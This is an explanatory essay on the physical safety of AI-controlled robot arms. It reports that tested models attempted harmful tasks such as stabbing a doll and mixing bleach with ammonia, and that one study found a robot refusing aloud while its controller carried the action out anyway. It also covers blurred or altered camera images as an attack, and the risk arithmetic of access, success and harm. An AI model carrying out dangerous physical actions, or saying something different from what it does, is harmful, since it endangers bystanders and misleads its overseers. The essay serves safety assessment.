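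A robot may also simply follow a dangerous instruction. In September 2026, the company Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which it asked models to do dangerous things with a pair of real robot arms, without trying to trick them. The five tasks included stabbing a baby doll, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Excluding the doll task, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the dangerous action in 158 of 160 trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. On the doll task, Fable refused all 20 times, while Astra never refused on safety grounds.

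A perturbation could hardly have raised the result of 158 out of 160, so the model's robustness to altered images was irrelevant on those four tasks if the attacker had permission to give orders.

The Robot Report describes research called BadRobot, in which a robot sometimes refused a dangerous command aloud while its motion controller carried it out. Because a verbal refusal doesn't guarantee that the arm stays still, a tester has to score the movement as well as the reply.

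### A blurred camera

Robocurve's next test, RoboSpoof, in November 2026, examined what happens when a model can't see the danger. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes how five models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon) took turns controlling a real two-armed robot using pictures from three cameras. Each model chose a movement, received new pictures and chose again.

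The five tasks were stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, lowering a power socket into water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing bleach with ammonia, and serving someone a drink from a bleach bottle. The right response to all five was to refuse. Robocurve ran 300 trials with clear pictures, 300 with every picture blurred, and 300 with pictures altered to make the scene look harmless. For example, the altered pictures showed an apple in place of the doll, which was still on the table.

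| Pictures | Dangerous tasks attempted |
|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 of 300 (97%) |

The blur did not change the operator's request, and applying it did not require a search, access to the models' weights or any knowledge of the models. In the knife task, the models tried to stab the blurred doll in 85% of trials.

The 97% result for altered pictures is less surprising than it looks, because a model that is shown an apple and told to stab it has no reason to refuse. No model that relies on those cameras could do better. The result shows that the models relied on their cameras, which every camera-controlled robot has to do to some extent. The blurred pictures are a fairer test of judgement, because a model can detect the blur and stop or ask for help.

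Gemini 4 Argon left tasks unattempted more often than the other four models. It attempted 45% of the tasks with blurred pictures, while each of the others attempted 97–100%. With altered pictures, it attempted 85%, and the totals imply that the others attempted every task if all five models had the same number of trials.

ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) points out that the researchers supplied both the dangerous instructions and the altered video, so no model started a dangerous task on its own. The score also counts attempts, not harm. The bottles were empty and the socket had no power. Antipov reports that a separate AI model judged the attempts and that nobody checked where the objects ended up.

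The 300 trials in each condition also came from only five models and five tasks, so they are not independent. The choice of tasks seems to matter a great deal. With clear pictures, the RoboSpoof models attempted 27% of the tasks, whereas in RoboHarm two of the same models attempted nearly everything except the doll task.

The most important difference between blur and small perturbations is that blur can happen without an attacker, for example from a greasy fingerprint on the lens. An attacker with access to the camera feed can also blur the pictures more easily than they can compute a perturbation within 8/255. An owner with time for only one digital test might learn more from progressively blurring the pictures and recording when the robot stops to ask for help.

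### What attackers have done

In known break-ins, attackers have used ordinary security flaws. In 2024, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that somebody had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. Ecovacs attributed the break-ins to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other services. The attackers could drive the robots and watch through their cameras, so they had no need to change an image's pixels by a few brightness levels.

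Activant Capital's *How to break a robot* (2026), an investor's essay, points to UniPwn, a published exploit for robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. UniPwn gives an attacker within Bluetooth range full control of the robot. Researchers developed it, and it isn't evidence of a crime, but it shows what a capable attacker could use instead of an adversarial image.

Other well-known incidents had no attacker. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its driverless cars in six US cities after empty cars converged on an Atlanta neighbourhood and blocked its roads, according to Activant Capital. Nobody was hurt. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts robot accidents from 1979, 1981 and 1984. In 1979, a robot killed a worker at a Ford factory in Michigan after a problem with the automated inventory system.

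We can't tell from these cases how often attackers use adversarial images. A stolen password leaves a record in a login log and a hijacked loudspeaker is hard to miss, but if a faint change to a video feed makes a robot drop a cup, the owner will probably blame the robot. Attackers may also change their methods as more robots run policies whose weights anyone can download. Still, an owner who must choose between fixing weak passwords and hardening a policy against perturbations of size 8/255 has good reason to start with the passwords.

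### Access, success and harm

An owner can combine these considerations by estimating the risk from each route separately. For a route *r*, let *A* mean that somebody gains the necessary access and uses it within a year, *S* that the attack then succeeds, and *H* that the success injures somebody. If the routes rarely coincide, the yearly chance of an injury is about

$$\text{Risk} \approx \sum_r P(A_r)\; P(S_r \mid A_r)\; P(H_r \mid S_r)$$

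A digital test helps estimate only the middle factor, and only for attacks through the camera feed. It measures how often one kind of change works, but an attacker may choose another. If the test ran in simulation, the owner also has to assume that the real arm would fail in the same way.

The following figures are invented to show how the factors combine.

| Route | Access and attempt in a year | Success given access | Injury given success | Yearly risk |
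|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on the feed | 0.1% | 100% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Printed patch | 2% | 50% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Misleading sign | 2% | 60% | 5% | 0.06% |
| Stolen login | 0.5% | 100% | 20% | 0.1% |

The noise has a perfect success rate but contributes only about 2% of the total risk of 0.215%. Making the policy immune to it would reduce the total by at most about 2%, since an attacker who can no longer use noise may blur or replace the pictures instead. The ranking would change for a robot that has secure passwords and is off limits to visitors but has a networked camera that is easy to break into.

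The share of attempted tasks that a model completes has to be measured separately. Tom's Hardware reports that in RoboHarm, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 dangerous tasks it attempted, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80. There were therefore about 1.6 times as many attempts as completed tasks for Astra, and 2.4 times as many for Fable. This gap is not lasting protection, because a more capable model would complete more of the tasks it attempts.

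Safeguards outside the model reduce the last factor, the chance of injury, whatever route the attacker takes. *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher's essay from the Oxford Martin School, recommends safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as protected zones around people. If such a zone halved the chance of injury on every route in the table, the total risk would fall from 0.215% to about 0.108%. This reduction is more than 20 times the reduction from making the policy immune to faint noise. The estimate assumes that the attacker can't reach the sensors the zone relies on.
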